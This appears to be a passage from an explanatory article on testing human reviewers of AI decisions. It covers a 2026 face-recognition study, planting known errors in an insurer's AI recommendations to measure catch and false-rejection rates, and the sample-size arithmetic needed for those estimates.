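In a 2026 study, David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder and his colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of telling faces apart, and compared human judgements with those of six face-recognition systems. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), scores varied widely, and the systems agreed most with the people who scored highest. Dobolyi argues that an organisation should measure a reviewer's skill at the task, as it would an AI model's, because an average person may be no better than the software.

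The study supports testing people before giving them the job, but people who agree with an algorithm won't necessarily catch its mistakes. If they rely on the same resemblances as the software, they may also accept the same false matches. A police force choosing reviewers should therefore include in its test pairs of faces that the software wrongly matched, and compare how many of these each candidate rejects.

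It should also test candidates on rare targets. *Individual differences* found that differences between people predict how well they search for targets that seldom appear. Choosing reviewers on this basis could help where instructions and slower responses have not. In Berger's calculations, the tree was between 5.6 and 17 points more accurate than AI advice with a highly skilled tie-breaker, and up to 3.3 points less accurate with a weak one.

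### Testing a review step

An employer can measure the catch rate by inserting known errors into reviewers' normal work, much as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. The errors should be about as rare as natural ones, and reviewers should have their usual queue and time limits. The insurer would record how many planted errors and how many good recommendations each assessor rejects, and how long she takes. If she approves a planted refusal, a second person would need to stop the letter from going out.

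To find the false rejection rate, someone has to check the assessor's overrides against the evidence. This is manageable, because an assessor who rejects 5% of 8,000 good recommendations produces 400 files to check, enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point.

The insurer should then compare the results with what the AI would have achieved alone on the same files. If ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the assessor catches seven, she improves overall accuracy only if she rejects fewer than seven of the 990 good ones, a false rejection rate of about 0.7%. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false rejection, she can reject up to 63 good recommendations, or 6.4%, before the review does more harm than good.

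The number of errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a catch rate C and a margin of error w, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

n = 1.96² × C × (1 − C) / w²

With a catch rate of 70% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81 errors. A margin of five points requires about 323. These figures apply to one assessor, or to a team whose members are equally good. If ten assessors share 81 errors, each sees about eight, which is far too few to tell the good assessors from the poor ones.

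If the insurer plants errors in 1% of files, reviewers must handle about 8,100 files to see 81 planted errors. Planting errors more often would be faster, but it would also make them less rare, which could raise the catch rate. Even planting at 1% doubles the error rate of a system that is already wrong 1% of the time.

Planted errors also have to resemble natural ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may look artificial. Corrected mistakes are real, but a test based on them will probably overstate the catch rate because it leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. To include those, the insurer would have to check a random sample of ordinary files against the evidence, including files whose recommendations were accepted. At a natural error rate of 1%, it would have to check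 about 8,000 files to find 81 errors.
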